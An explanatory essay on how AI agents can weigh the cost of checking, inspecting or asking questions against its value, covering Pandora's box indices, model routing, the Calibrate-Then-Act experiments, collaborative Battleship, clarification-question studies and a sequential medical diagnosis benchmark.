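Each index comes from comparing stopping now with opening one more box and then stopping. The one-step rule uses the same comparison. Following it can't make Pandora stop too early here, because opening a box reveals everything about that box and nothing about the others. But she would still open the wrong box first, because box 2 has the larger immediate gain.

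A box's bad outcomes have no effect on its index. If box 1 contained 50 instead of nothing in the other 70% of cases, its index would still be 80, because the reason to open it early is the chance of ending the search. For boxes that contain either a prize R, with probability *p*, or nothing, the index is R − c/p. When the prizes are all the same, Pandora should therefore start with the box with the highest probability of success per unit of cost. This is also known to be the best way to look for a lost object.

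Small changes to the problem can make the rule fail. If Pandora may open only one of the two boxes, she should open box 2. If the prizes are correlated, a box can be worth opening for what it reveals about the others, and Weitzman doubted that any simple rule could account for this.

### Taking a box unopened

Most AI agents can commit without checking, such as by answering from memory or handing over code they have never run. With this option, the Pandora in the example should now take box 2 unopened if she finds box 1 empty, because she would accept whatever it contained anyway. Her plan then yields 24 + 0.7 × 48 = 57.6.

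Opening box 2 is still worthwhile if she has a decent alternative. Suppose box 2 is the only closed box left and she holds a prize worth *v*. If *v* is below 20, she should take box 2 unopened. If *v* is between 20 and 55, she should open it and keep the better prize. If *v* is above 55, she should keep the prize she has. The upper limit, 55, is the index, and the lower limit, 20, is the backup value, which solves E[max(v − X, 0)] = c.

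The new option can also change the order of inspection. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) gives the example of a student with offers from two schools. Visiting a school costs 0.25 and reveals how well it suits the student. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and school B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. Their indices are 4 and 2.5, so a student who must visit a school before enrolling should visit A first.

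A student who may enrol without a visit should visit B first. If B is worth 0, the student can enrol at A without visiting, because A is certain to be better. If B is worth 3, visiting A is worthwhile because it might be worth 5. This plan yields 2.63 on average, compared with 2.56 for starting with A.

Suppose the student has already found a third school to be worth 2 and can fall back on it. The student should then visit A next, which yields 2.69, compared with 2.63 for B. (Doval uses a third school worth 1.5, at which the two orders tie, but at any value slightly above that, visiting A first is better.) The right order can depend on what the student has already found, so no fixed ranking of the boxes works in general.

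Finding the best policy is also NP-hard, as Fu, Li and Liu (2022) prove in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*. This means that a fast general method for finding it could also be used to solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. They also give a method that gets as close to the best payoff as desired, though greater accuracy takes more computation. According to *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022), the best stopping thresholds are quick to compute for any given order of boxes, so the hard part is choosing the order.

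### Choosing which AI model to use

A router is a program that sends each query to one of several AI models. Finding out how well each model would do takes computation. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* treats each model as a box. The router always has an estimate that takes little computation, the model's average score on similar past queries, and it can spend more computation to get a better one. For mathematics problems, a small language model produces the better estimate by reading the first 20 tokens of the candidate model's reasoning.

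Since the router may choose a model without inspecting it, the method uses a simplified policy. It sets aside one model, which the router can still choose uninspected, and applies Weitzman's rule to the others. It simulates setting aside each model in turn, as well as setting aside none, and uses whichever option does best. Because a query that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others, the method also recalculates the indices after each inspection.

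The experiments covered mathematics, factual questions with and without document retrieval, and a choice among more than 100 models. Each score below is the total cost of inspections plus the shortfall from the best model in hindsight, averaged over a range of costs per inspection. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Mathematics | Factual questions | Over 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap estimates only | 0.117 | 0.150 | 0.393 |
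| Inspect every model | 0.128 | 0.141 | 2.356 |
| Inspect at random | 0.175 | 0.162 | 0.438 |
| Inspect close calls | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.389 |
| Pandora's rule | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.386 |

The random and close-call methods both took their total number of inspections from Pandora's rule, and neither can determine it alone. Random inspection, which then chose only among the inspected models, did worse than the cheap estimates alone in all three tests, so the right number of inspections is not enough. The close-call method inspects models whose cheap estimates are close to the best one, and it did almost as well as Pandora's rule. The indices' main advantage over this simpler method is that they also determine how much to inspect at a given price. *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (2026) applies similar indices when the agent has to learn the models' quality and costs as queries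 arrive.

### Telling a language model the odds

An ordinary program does the arithmetic in these routers. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether a language model can weigh a check against its cost by itself when told the odds. The paper observed that agents often follow fixed habits instead of weighing the two. For example, the coding agent SWE-agent starts by reading through the existing code, whatever the task.

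They describe all their tasks in the same way. Some fact about the world is hidden, and there is a prior over what it might be. At each step the agent either explores, which reveals something about the hidden fact, or commits to an answer, which ends the task. Its reward is

R = D × (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong)

where D starts at 1 and shrinks with every exploratory step. A check with a discount factor of 0.9 takes away 10% of whatever the agent would have won. The price is thus a share of the reward, not a fixed sum, and an agent that would probably fail without the check has little to lose by making it.

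| Task | Hidden fact | Source of the odds | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Which of three boxes holds the prize | Stated in the problem | Open a box |
| Lookup | Whether the model can answer unaided | The model's own confidence, corrected | Retrieve a document |
| File reading | The format of a data file | A small network that reads the file name | Test one feature of the format, or run code |

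Calibrate-Then-Act uses a separate step to estimate the odds and add them to the model's prompt. The model then decides what to do. The experiments used Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-8B, which can either write out its reasoning before it acts or respond at once.

### The three-box game

In the first task, one of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The model may commit to a box or open one to check it, and each opening multiplies its eventual reward by the discount factor. The game breaks two of Weitzman's assumptions, since the model may take a box unopened, and finding one box empty raises the odds that each of the others holds the prize. His index therefore doesn't apply, but with only three boxes the best strategy is easy to calculate exactly by working backwards.

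Ding and colleagues ran 100 games with different odds and with discount factors between 0 and 1. They counted how often the model's play matched this reference policy.

| Method | Games that match | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 100% | 0.649 |
| No odds, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No odds, with reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Odds, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Odds and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |

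The jump from 23% to 94% exaggerates how badly the model played without the odds. An agent that doesn't know the odds can match the reference policy only by luck, because it can't tell which box is the favourite. If all the discount factors were equally common, an ideal agent without the odds would earn about 0.50 per game on average, and the model earned 0.476. Knowing the odds would raise the ideal agent's average by about 0.15, and the model gained about that much from them.

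The model benefited from knowing the odds only when it could reason first. In one game, the boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and the discount factor was 0.2. Without reasoning, the model opened the least likely box, then the most likely one, and then guessed the third, by which time even a correct guess was worth only 0.04. With reasoning, it calculated that committing to the most likely box immediately was worth 0.68, while checking that box first was worth 0.192, so it committed immediately.

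### A shortcut that is exact only for two boxes

The rule for optimal play in the paper's main text is to commit to the most likely box if its probability exceeds the discount factor, and otherwise to check it. This is exactly right with two boxes, because one check reveals where the prize is. Checking is therefore worth the discount factor, and committing is worth the probability of the most likely box.

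With three boxes, a check that finds the favourite empty still leaves the agent unsure. Let *q* be the probability of the favourite, γ the discount factor, and V the value of the game that remains if the favourite is empty. Then

Value of committing = q
Value of checking first = γ × (q + (1 − q) × V)

V is normally below 1, so checking is worth less than γ, and committing can be right even when *q* is below γ. Suppose the three boxes have probabilities of 0.64, 0.20 and 0.16, and the discount factor is 0.65. If the agent checks the favourite and finds it empty, the other two boxes have probabilities of about 0.56 and 0.44. Checking again is then better than guessing, and V is 0.65. Checking the favourite first is therefore worth 0.65 × (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.65), or about 0.57, while committing is worth 0.64. The agent should commit, although under the short rule it would check. The rule can err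 only by making the agent check when committing is better.

The error doesn't affect the 94% match rate, because Ding and colleagues scored the games against the algorithm in their appendix. That algorithm compares the two values above at every step, and the accompanying proof uses the same comparison. The match rate therefore measures agreement with correct play in the three-box game. Scoring against the short rule would have penalized a model that calculated correctly in games like this one.

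### Looking up a fact

The second task used 1,000 questions about obscure facts. The model could answer from memory or first retrieve a document, and the discount factor for retrieving varied from 0.1 to 0.65. Retrieval is worthwhile if

discount factor × probability of a correct answer with the document ≥ probability of a correct answer without it

The model answered 57.8% of questions correctly when it always retrieved. At that accuracy and a discount factor of 0.4, it should retrieve only if its chance of answering correctly unaided is below about 23%.

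The prompt included the accuracy with retrieval in every condition. Calibrate-Then-Act added the model's chance of answering correctly without retrieval, to which the model's stated confidence was a poor guide. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.618. The model answered 22.6% of the questions correctly without help, so its stated confidence must typically have been about 84%. A model that relied on such confidence estimates would never look anything up at these prices.

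Ding and colleagues corrected this with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from stated confidence to the accuracy observed on earlier questions. The correction reduced the error to 0.029.

| Method | Questions looked up | Correct | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always look up | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model without reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
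| Model with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model with reasoning and odds | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

A rule that looked up the answer whenever the discount factor was above 0.39, whatever the question, would score about 0.26. The reasoning model scored higher than that even without the corrected odds, so its decisions about when to look things up must have depended partly on which questions it could answer.

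Adding the odds raised the reward by only 0.010, and Ding and colleagues report no significance test for this task. The pattern of decisions changed more clearly. When they plotted each decision against the model's confidence and the discount factor, the decisions made without the odds were largely scattered, while those made with the odds fell mostly on the correct side of the line that separates worthwhile lookups from wasteful ones. The small gain suggests that many of the misplaced lookups were close calls that reduced the reward only slightly.

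### Reading a file of unknown format

In the third task, the model had to write code that loads a table of data and answers a question about it. The table could use commas, semicolons or tabs between values, could use single or double quotation marks, and might have an extra line at the top to skip. The code worked only if it got all three features right. The model could test any feature and always get the correct answer, or run code based on a guess and see the result. Each test and each run had its own discount factor.

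File names contained hints, such as "_tsv" for tabs. Ding and colleagues trained a very small network to estimate the odds for each feature from the file name, and its best guesses were right 67% of the time.

Whether the agent should test first depends on how much a run discounts the reward compared with a test. Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.9 and the likeliest format has a 40% chance of being right. The agent can test all three features and then run its code, or run the code at once and test only if it fails. If a run discounts the reward as much as half a test, running at once has an expected reward of 0.77, compared with 0.69 for testing first. If a run discounts it as much as four tests, testing first is better, by 0.48 to 0.45.

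The experiment used four settings, in which one run discounted the reward as much as 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 tests. Ding and colleagues prompted the model with and without the odds, and also trained it by reinforcement learning to maximize the discounted reward. The table gives averages over 300 test tasks at all four settings.

| Method | Tests | Code runs | Correct | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
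| Prompt with odds | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Reinforcement learning with odds | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

The odds again helped only a little, raising the reward after training by 0.009, or about 3.5%. The paper's significance tests show where this gain came from. Each entry below is the average advantage of the model trained with the odds over another method. An asterisk marks a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

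| Price of a code run, in tests | Over always testing first | Over always running code first | Over ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.085* | +0.015 | +0.022* |
| 1 | +0.051* | +0.006 | +0.012* |
| 2 | +0.017* | +0.015 | +0.003 |
| 4 | −0.002 | +0.029* | −0.001 |

Using the odds improved on ordinary reinforcement learning when the price of running code was low, but made no clear difference when a run cost two tests or more. The middle column compares the trained model with a rule of always running code first, which also used the odds to choose its guess. At three of the four prices, the trained model was not significantly better than this rule, so some of the benefit comes from guessing the format well rather than from weighing prices. The trained model's advantage is that it was never significantly worse than either fixed rule, while neither rule did well at every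 price.

Bad odds can do harm. Ding and colleagues also gave the trained model odds of lower quality.

| Odds given to the model | Best guesses that are right | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| From the small network | 67% | 0.269 |
| The same with many errors added | 52% | 0.251 |
| All options equally likely | 46% | 0.251 |
| Confident and mostly wrong | 33% | 0.203 |

Ding and colleagues emphasise that performance falls smoothly as the odds get worse. But the second row is no better than the third, so odds with that many errors gave no benefit. Both rows are also below the 0.259 that ordinary reinforcement learning achieved without odds. Confidently wrong odds were far more harmful than uninformative ones.

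### Training that settles on one habit

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the reward, but the resulting model always ran a test before its first attempt at code, even when running code was penalized half as much as running a test. It did this although its prompt stated both discount factors and the file names in its training data contained the same hints that the small network used.

The training method may explain this. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once all eight attempts begin with a test, none of them can show that running the code first would have scored higher. The model that received the odds kept varying its approach with the price, perhaps because the numbers in its prompt gave it a reason to try both testing first and running the code first.

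Training can also lead an agent to almost stop using a tool. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about the spatial layout of images and can use a tool to locate objects in them. During reinforcement learning on 1,200 questions, its tool use fell from about 20% of the time to about 2%, and the same thing happened with 6,000 questions. Accuracy rose steadily over the same period, so the tool may have added little on those questions. But an agent that rarely uses a tool gets few chances to learn when it would help.

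### Leaving the calculation to a program

Calibrate-Then-Act gives the model the odds and lets it choose, whereas *Bellman Language Models* (2026) has the model estimate the odds and a program choose. The paper tests this on a simulated coding agent with 46 possible states, few enough to calculate the average time per task under any policy. Anthropic's model Claude estimated the probabilities of each move's outcomes from a one-page description, and a program then used those estimates to work out the best move in every state.

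The resulting policy took 29.94 minutes per task, the same as a policy based on the true probabilities. When Claude chose the moves itself, it averaged 32.96 minutes with quick judgements and 32.21 minutes when it first reasoned about what each move would reveal. Its moves matched those of the true-probability policy in only 54% of states with quick judgements and 59% with reasoning. Claude's estimates were good enough, so it lost time because it chose moves poorly. Good play in three-box games evidently doesn't guarantee good play in longer problems, even for a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B. However, Claude had also written the simulated world, including its probabilities, so its estimates may be better there than they would be for real software.

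A program also needs the right probabilities, which may not be the obvious ones. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, consider an agent that must choose its tools before it starts work, from a list ranked by likely usefulness. The task succeeds only if the agent has every tool it needs. Suppose the probability that it already has enough tools is 0.6, and adding the next one carries a penalty of 0.1, on a scale where success is worth 1. If there is a 30% chance that this tool is the only one missing, it is worth adding. If the chance is 5%, adding it alone is not worthwhile. The probability of having enough tools is 0.6 in both cases, so a rule of adding tools until that probability passes a threshold would treat them the same, even with perfect calibration.

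Feng and colleagues instead trained a stopping rule on past tasks, using the difference in payoff between stopping at each point and continuing to the best later stopping point. In live tests on customer-service tasks for an online shop, the agent with this rule received 4.4 information-gathering tools on average, down from 7, and completed about as many tasks as before.

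## Asking questions: a board game and an unclear request

When an agent asks a person for information, it has to come up with the question, the answer may be wrong, and the exchange mostly takes up the person's time. A version of the board game Battleship isolates the first two problems, because it limits the number of questions but attaches no penalty to asking them. Studies of unclear user requests also include a penalty for asking.

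### Collaborative Battleship

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) had people and language models play Battleship in pairs. Four ships, each two to five squares long, are hidden on an 8×8 grid. On each turn one player, the Captain, either shoots at a square or asks a question. The other player, the Spotter, sees the whole board but can only answer yes or no. The Captain has 40 shots and 15 questions and tries to sink every ship in as few shots as possible.

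Because there are about a billion possible boards, the researchers' program represents the Captain's beliefs by a random sample of boards that fit the squares revealed so far, and weights each one by its probability. A language model turns each question into a short piece of code that computes the true answer for any board. The probability that the true answer is yes, *p*, is the total weight of the boards for which the code returns yes.

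Spotters make mistakes, so the program treats each answer as wrong with probability ε, which was 0.1 in the experiments. After a yes, it multiplies the weight of every "yes" board by 0.9 and of every "no" board by 0.1, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the "yes" boards started with half the weight, they now have 90% of it. The "no" boards stay in the sample, so one wrong answer cannot eliminate the true board.

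The expected information gain from a question is

Information gain = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability x. The first term is the uncertainty about what the Spotter will say. The second is the part of it that comes from the Spotter's errors and reveals nothing about the board. The gain is highest when *p* is one half, which makes the first term 1. With 10% errors the second term is 0.469, so no question can give more than 0.531 bits. A question with a 10% chance of a true yes gives 0.21 bits, and a question whose true answer the Captain already knows gives none.

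### Whether to ask or shoot

To choose a question, the program has the language model propose several and picks the one with the highest information gain. It then compares asking that question with shooting at once. The Captain should ask if

γ × Σ P(answer) × (best hit probability after that answer) > best hit probability now

The sum is over the two possible answers, and γ, set at 0.95, slightly favours shooting now.

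Suppose the Captain has hit one square of a two-square ship, and the other square is equally likely to be above, below, to the left or to the right. The best shot has a 25% chance of hitting. If the Captain first asks whether the ship is vertical, either answer puts 90% of the probability on two of the four squares, which raises the best shot's chance to 45%. Discounted by a factor of 0.95, that is about 43%, which is still more than 25%, so the Captain should ask.

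To calculate the value of asking a question, the Captain has to choose the best square separately for each possible answer. The formula printed in the paper instead averages over the answers for a single square. That average always equals the square's current probability, so the formula, taken literally, would never favour asking. The agents in the experiments asked many questions, so the program presumably chose the best square for each answer.

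This one-step rule selects a question by its information gain, then evaluates it by its effect on the next shot. It can therefore pass over a question that would have improved the next shot in favor of one that gives more bits about a distant ship. Using two standards probably does little harm in Battleship, because the Captain must sink every ship and almost any fact about their positions will help eventually.

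### What the games showed

Grand and colleagues recruited 42 people, who played 126 games in 21 pairs and earned a bonus of 20 cents for each hit, minus 10 cents for each miss. The language models played as Captain on the same 18 boards three times each, for a total of 54 games per strategy. Their Spotter was always GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025. The targeting score combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found, and is 1 when a player sinks every ship without a miss. A question is redundant if its information gain is zero.

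| Captain | Targeting score | Questions per game | Bits per question | Redundant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 8.2 | 0.351 | 2.8% |
| Program that shoots at the likeliest square and never asks | 0.614 | 0 | – | – |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 14.9 | 0.242 | 18.5% |
| Llama-4-Scout, program picks questions | 0.393 | 14.8 | 0.469 | 0.2% |
| Llama-4-Scout, program picks shots | 0.685 | 14.3 | 0.266 | 14.6% |
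| Llama-4-Scout, program picks both | 0.741 | 13.9 | 0.479 | 0.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout, full method | 0.764 | 15.0 | 0.490 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 14.1 | 0.296 | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o, full method | 0.782 | 15.0 | 0.513 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 8.0 | 0.470 | 0.2% |

The full method also uses the rule for deciding whether to ask or shoot. With this method, Llama-4-Scout, a small model from Meta, beat people in 82% of matched games and beat GPT-5 in 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost.

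When the program picked only the questions, Llama-4-Scout learned almost twice as many bits from each one, but its score rose by only 0.026. GPT-4o's rose by 0.021. The models still chose their own shots, and they were bad at working out what the answers implied about each square. Calculations of the value of information assume that an agent updates its beliefs correctly and then acts well, and these models did neither. Even with better questions, Llama-4-Scout scored far below the program that asks no questions. When the program also picked the shots, the same improvement in questions raised the score by 0.056.

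Of Llama-4-Scout's total improvement of 0.397, 0.247 only brings it level with the program that never asks questions, which aims well without a language model. The remaining 0.150 came from asking questions. Llama-4-Scout's own questions added 0.071, better questions another 0.056, and better timing 0.023.

Timing matters because players can ask only 15 questions. Llama-4-Scout on its own tended to use them all early, before its shots had revealed much to ask about. People and GPT-5 asked several at the start and saved others for later. They also asked only about eight in total, but this doesn't show that they judged well when to stop, since there was no reward for leaving questions unused. People did have some reason to ask fewer, because they had to wait for a partner to reply. Agents using the full method asked nearly all 15, which is the right choice when questions are free and the agent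 can use the answers.

The method needs a model of the world that a program can sample from. Grand and colleagues wrote one by hand for Battleship. They repeated the experiment with Guess Who?, where the player has eight questions to identify one of 100 characters. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 62% to 90%. In that game too, a program can list every possibility and check each question against the list. An agent that receives a vague request has no such list unless somebody writes one or a language model generates one.

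### Charging for the user's time

The framework of Dong and colleagues uses the value of information to decide which questions to ask about an unclear request. The agent considers a few closed questions, subtracts the same fixed penalty from the value of each, and asks the one with the highest net value. It repeats this until no question's value exceeds the penalty.

A language model supplies the probabilities. It states how likely each possible user intent is, and it predicts how a user with that intent would answer each question. The utilities come from the researchers, who tested the method on four tasks:

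| Task | What the agent must find out | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions | Which of 100 animals the user has in mind | 1 if correct |
| Medical diagnosis | Which of 15 diseases a patient has | 10 if correct |
| Flights | Which of three flights the user would prefer, given five past choices | Set by the user's hidden preferences |
| Online shopping | Which product the user wants, after the researchers deleted details from the request | 0 to 1, scored by GPT-4o |

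They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, prompting the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The models were GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In one example, the new method stopped at lower confidence when the stakes were lower. With the same penalty per question, it stopped after eight questions about an animal, when it was only 55% confident but had the right one, while the threshold method went on to 17. In the diagnosis, the threshold method stopped at 90% confidence with the wrong disease, while the new method asked a few more questions and got it right. Gemini's averages show a similar effect. When the penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.05, its questions about animals fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per game, but its questions to patients fell only from 7.6 to 7.0. GPT-4.1's question counts hardly changed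 with the penalty in either game.

### Where the prices come from

The paper's main result is a gain of up to 1.36 utility points "in high-cost settings". It comes from testing Gemini on the animal and diagnosis games combined, at five cost levels.

| Price per question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
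| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The method gained most at the middle price and lost at the two highest prices. The paper's accuracy figures imply that each score covers ten animal games and one diagnosis, with a maximum of 20 points, so 1.36 points is about 0.12 per game. Another table in the paper, for the same model, games and price, gives a margin of only 0.26 over the best alternative.

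At a price of 0.20, the agent made a loss, although it could have scored about zero by asking nothing. With sound probabilities, a one-step rule errs only by stopping too early, so an agent that asks too much must be overestimating what its questions are worth. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were less well calibrated for diagnoses than for animals. Picking the question with the highest estimated value probably makes the problem worse, because the model has often overestimated that question's value.

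The researchers, not users, set the rewards and the penalty for each question. With a penalty of 0.05, a question about an animal is worth asking if it raises the chance of a correct guess, worth 1, by more than 5 percentage points. A correct diagnosis is worth 10, so a question to a patient needs to raise the chance of one by only more than half a point. If a correct diagnosis were worth 1,000, the threshold would be 0.005 points, which is far finer than any language model's estimates.

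The penalty set for each question also affects which method scores best. With GPT-4.1 on the two games, asking a fixed 20 questions (10 for a diagnosis) beat the new method by 14.40 to 14.14 when the penalty was 0.01. At 0.05, the new method beat the best fixed number of questions by 9.07 to 8.30. In the shopping task at 0.05, never asking scored 0.54 and the new method 0.52. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a constant penalty per question is a simplification, and describe measuring the real burden on users as an open problem.

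### When the user can correct a mistake

If a mistake is easy to fix, the agent may do better to act on its best guess and let the user object. Suppose the agent is 70% sure what the user wants. Answering a question takes the user 1 unit of effort, and correcting a mistake takes 2 but is necessary only 30% of the time. If the user gets the right result either way, acting first takes 0.6 units of the user's effort on average, and asking first takes 1.

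Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent that makes this comparison. It imagines several things the user might mean, simulates how the user would answer a question or correct a wrong response, and picks the option with the higher net value. Net value includes a penalty for message length, which is zero within a word budget and then rises steadily, reaching the value of a perfect answer at twice the budget.

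On ambiguous factual questions, a version that maximised information gain and one that asked until its uncertainty had fallen far enough gave answers of about the same quality. But with GPT-5.4-mini, these versions asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When the simulated user could also correct wrong answers, only the agent that used the value of information made fewer demands on the user in total. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested models that reasoned before deciding whether to ask. Beyond a low level of reasoning effort, these models asked very few questions. They seem to have used the extra reasoning to improve their answer to one interpretation of the request.

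The users in these experiments were language models, which may be more helpful than people. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) recorded 79 sessions in which people answered an agent's questions and then reviewed its plans. When a plan was wrong, people left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of their replies, while an ordinary simulated user did so in 7%. In the example above, if each correction has a 43% chance of leaving out the necessary fact, the user sends an average of about 1.75 corrections for every mistake. Acting first then costs 1.05 on average, so asking first becomes slightly better.

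### Facts that change the plan

Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated user and tested whether agents ask about the right things. Their 43 tasks include routing vehicles and scheduling staff. The agent receives a request and some outdated records, and the user knows several facts missing from them. The user answers only questions about specific objects, so the agent learns nothing by asking whether there is anything else to know.

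Some of the missing facts change the best plan. Many of these have a "twin", a similar fact about another object that doesn't change the plan. In one task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the routes, and vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which doesn't. An agent that asks questions only to reduce its uncertainty has no reason to ask about one deadline rather than the other.

To measure how much a fact matters, an optimisation program finds the plan that does best in the worse of two cases, one where the fact holds and one where it doesn't, and records how far that plan could fall short. Unlike the value of information, this measure needs no prior. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the planner gains nothing by learning it. The true price of maltose does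 change the best blend, so it is worth asking about.

Tang and colleagues tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The three that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the twins. On the 17 large tasks with proven best plans, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the relevant facts and at least as large a share of the twins.

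The missing facts were the main obstacle. When the models had every fact from the start, 5–28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58–98% of their first plans when they had to ask. The agents could call an optimisation program themselves. They could have used it to solve a task with and without a suspected fact and asked only if the plan changed, though they would still have had to think of the fact.

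### Training a model to follow a stated price

Another approach is to give the model the price of a question and train it to respond appropriately. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained Google's small model Gemma 2 9B with the reward

accuracy − α × number of clarifying questions − β × number of words in the answer

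When a query is ambiguous, the model can answer one interpretation, answer several at once, or first ask which one the user means. Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100, and the prompt gives both penalties, α and β. If asking a question would raise expected accuracy by 5 points, the model should ask when α, the penalty for asking, is 2 but not when it is 20.

A second copy of the model played the user. For each query and pair of penalties, the two copies held many conversations, covering all the query's possible meanings. Berant and colleagues found the sequence of actions, such as asking and then answering, with the highest average reward across those meanings. They then trained the model on the best conversations that followed that sequence. Without the averaging, training would also have rewarded lucky guesses. In a test after one round, removing the averaging reduced the reward on ambiguous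 queries from 2.0 to −11.5.

The table shows how often each model asked a question at three prices. The two Gemini models had the prices in their prompts but no special training.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 30% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for asking rose, when it should have asked fewer. The newer Gemini 3 Flash did ask fewer, but it cut back less than the trained model. The trained model also adjusted smoothly to penalties that were not used in its training.

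The model's choices were less reliable on individual queries than on average. Berant and colleagues checked the queries for which raising α from 0 to 20 changed the best decision about asking. The model made the right change for 45% of those about general knowledge and 62% of those about financial documents.

Training also improved the questions. In one financial table, the row "Transition costs and project assets" appeared under two headings. The trained model asked which heading the user meant, while the untrained model asked what "less than 100 million" meant and then gave the wrong year. Poor questions can do harm even when asking carries no penalty. On general-knowledge queries with only one meaning, forcing the untrained model to ask first lowered its accuracy from 35.6 to 31.9. An ideal agent would never do worse by getting an answer without penalty, but the exchange evidently misled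 this model.

### What a question costs a person

Berant and colleagues leave it to future work to infer the penalties from users' behaviour. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) defines the quantity to measure as how much of the task reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of demand on their attention. It measures demand by counting the questions, then adding more for questions that are hard to read and for questions that were not worth asking. A language model scores both, and the researchers checked its scores against people's.

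The second penalty partly double-counts, because a useless question already lowers net value by burdening the user without improving the result. The penalty makes sense if users find useless questions more annoying than useful ones of the same length, which seems likely.

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else the person could be doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. Suppose the person has time to answer one more question today, and an answer would add 3 to the value of the first task or 8 to the value of the second. Asking about the first task means giving up the 8, even if the question is quick to read. The agent could instead search for the missing fact, which takes up its own time but leaves the person free to help with the second task.

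How much a question burdens the person also depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments by Adamczyk and Bailey, who showed that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task, and work by Mark and colleagues on how hard it is to recover from a badly timed one. An agent that treats every question as equally disruptive ignores both effects. Waiting for the reply may delay the agent little, since it can continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

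## Ordering medical tests at real prices

Researchers made up the price of a question in the studies of unclear requests, but hospitals publish prices for medical tests. A doctor may order many tests for a puzzling patient. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft AI used such prices to build the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which they describe in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*.

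The benchmark consists of 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published as diagnostic challenges between 2017 and 2025. The illnesses range from common ones, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, to extremely rare ones. Each case starts with a two- or three-sentence description of the patient, for example a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever, respiratory failure and shadows on his lungs. The doctor or model can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

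### A gatekeeper with the case file

A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file, including the answer, and gives a finding only when a request is specific. It refuses an order for "blood work" but gives the numbers if the order is for a complete blood count. It doesn't interpret results or offer hints.

Many requests concern tests that the published case doesn't mention. In pilot studies, the Gatekeeper replied that these results were not available, which hinted that the request was not part of the expected workup. It now invents a result that fits the rest of the case, without saying so. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 responses, both real and invented, flagged eight as possibly problematic and concluded that none revealed the diagnosis.

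Invented results may still make tests look more informative than they are, because the Gatekeeper has the correct diagnosis when it writes them. Nori and colleagues print the record of one case, a woman with breathlessness and swelling. Their system first proposed an immune disorder but moved it to third place after a normal blood test. It then ordered a biopsy and bone X-rays to check for a rare disease, and both results matched that disease. The Gatekeeper invented all three results, whereas real tests miss diseases and raise false alarms. The physicians' review checked whether results leaked the diagnosis but did not check whether they were too clear-cut.

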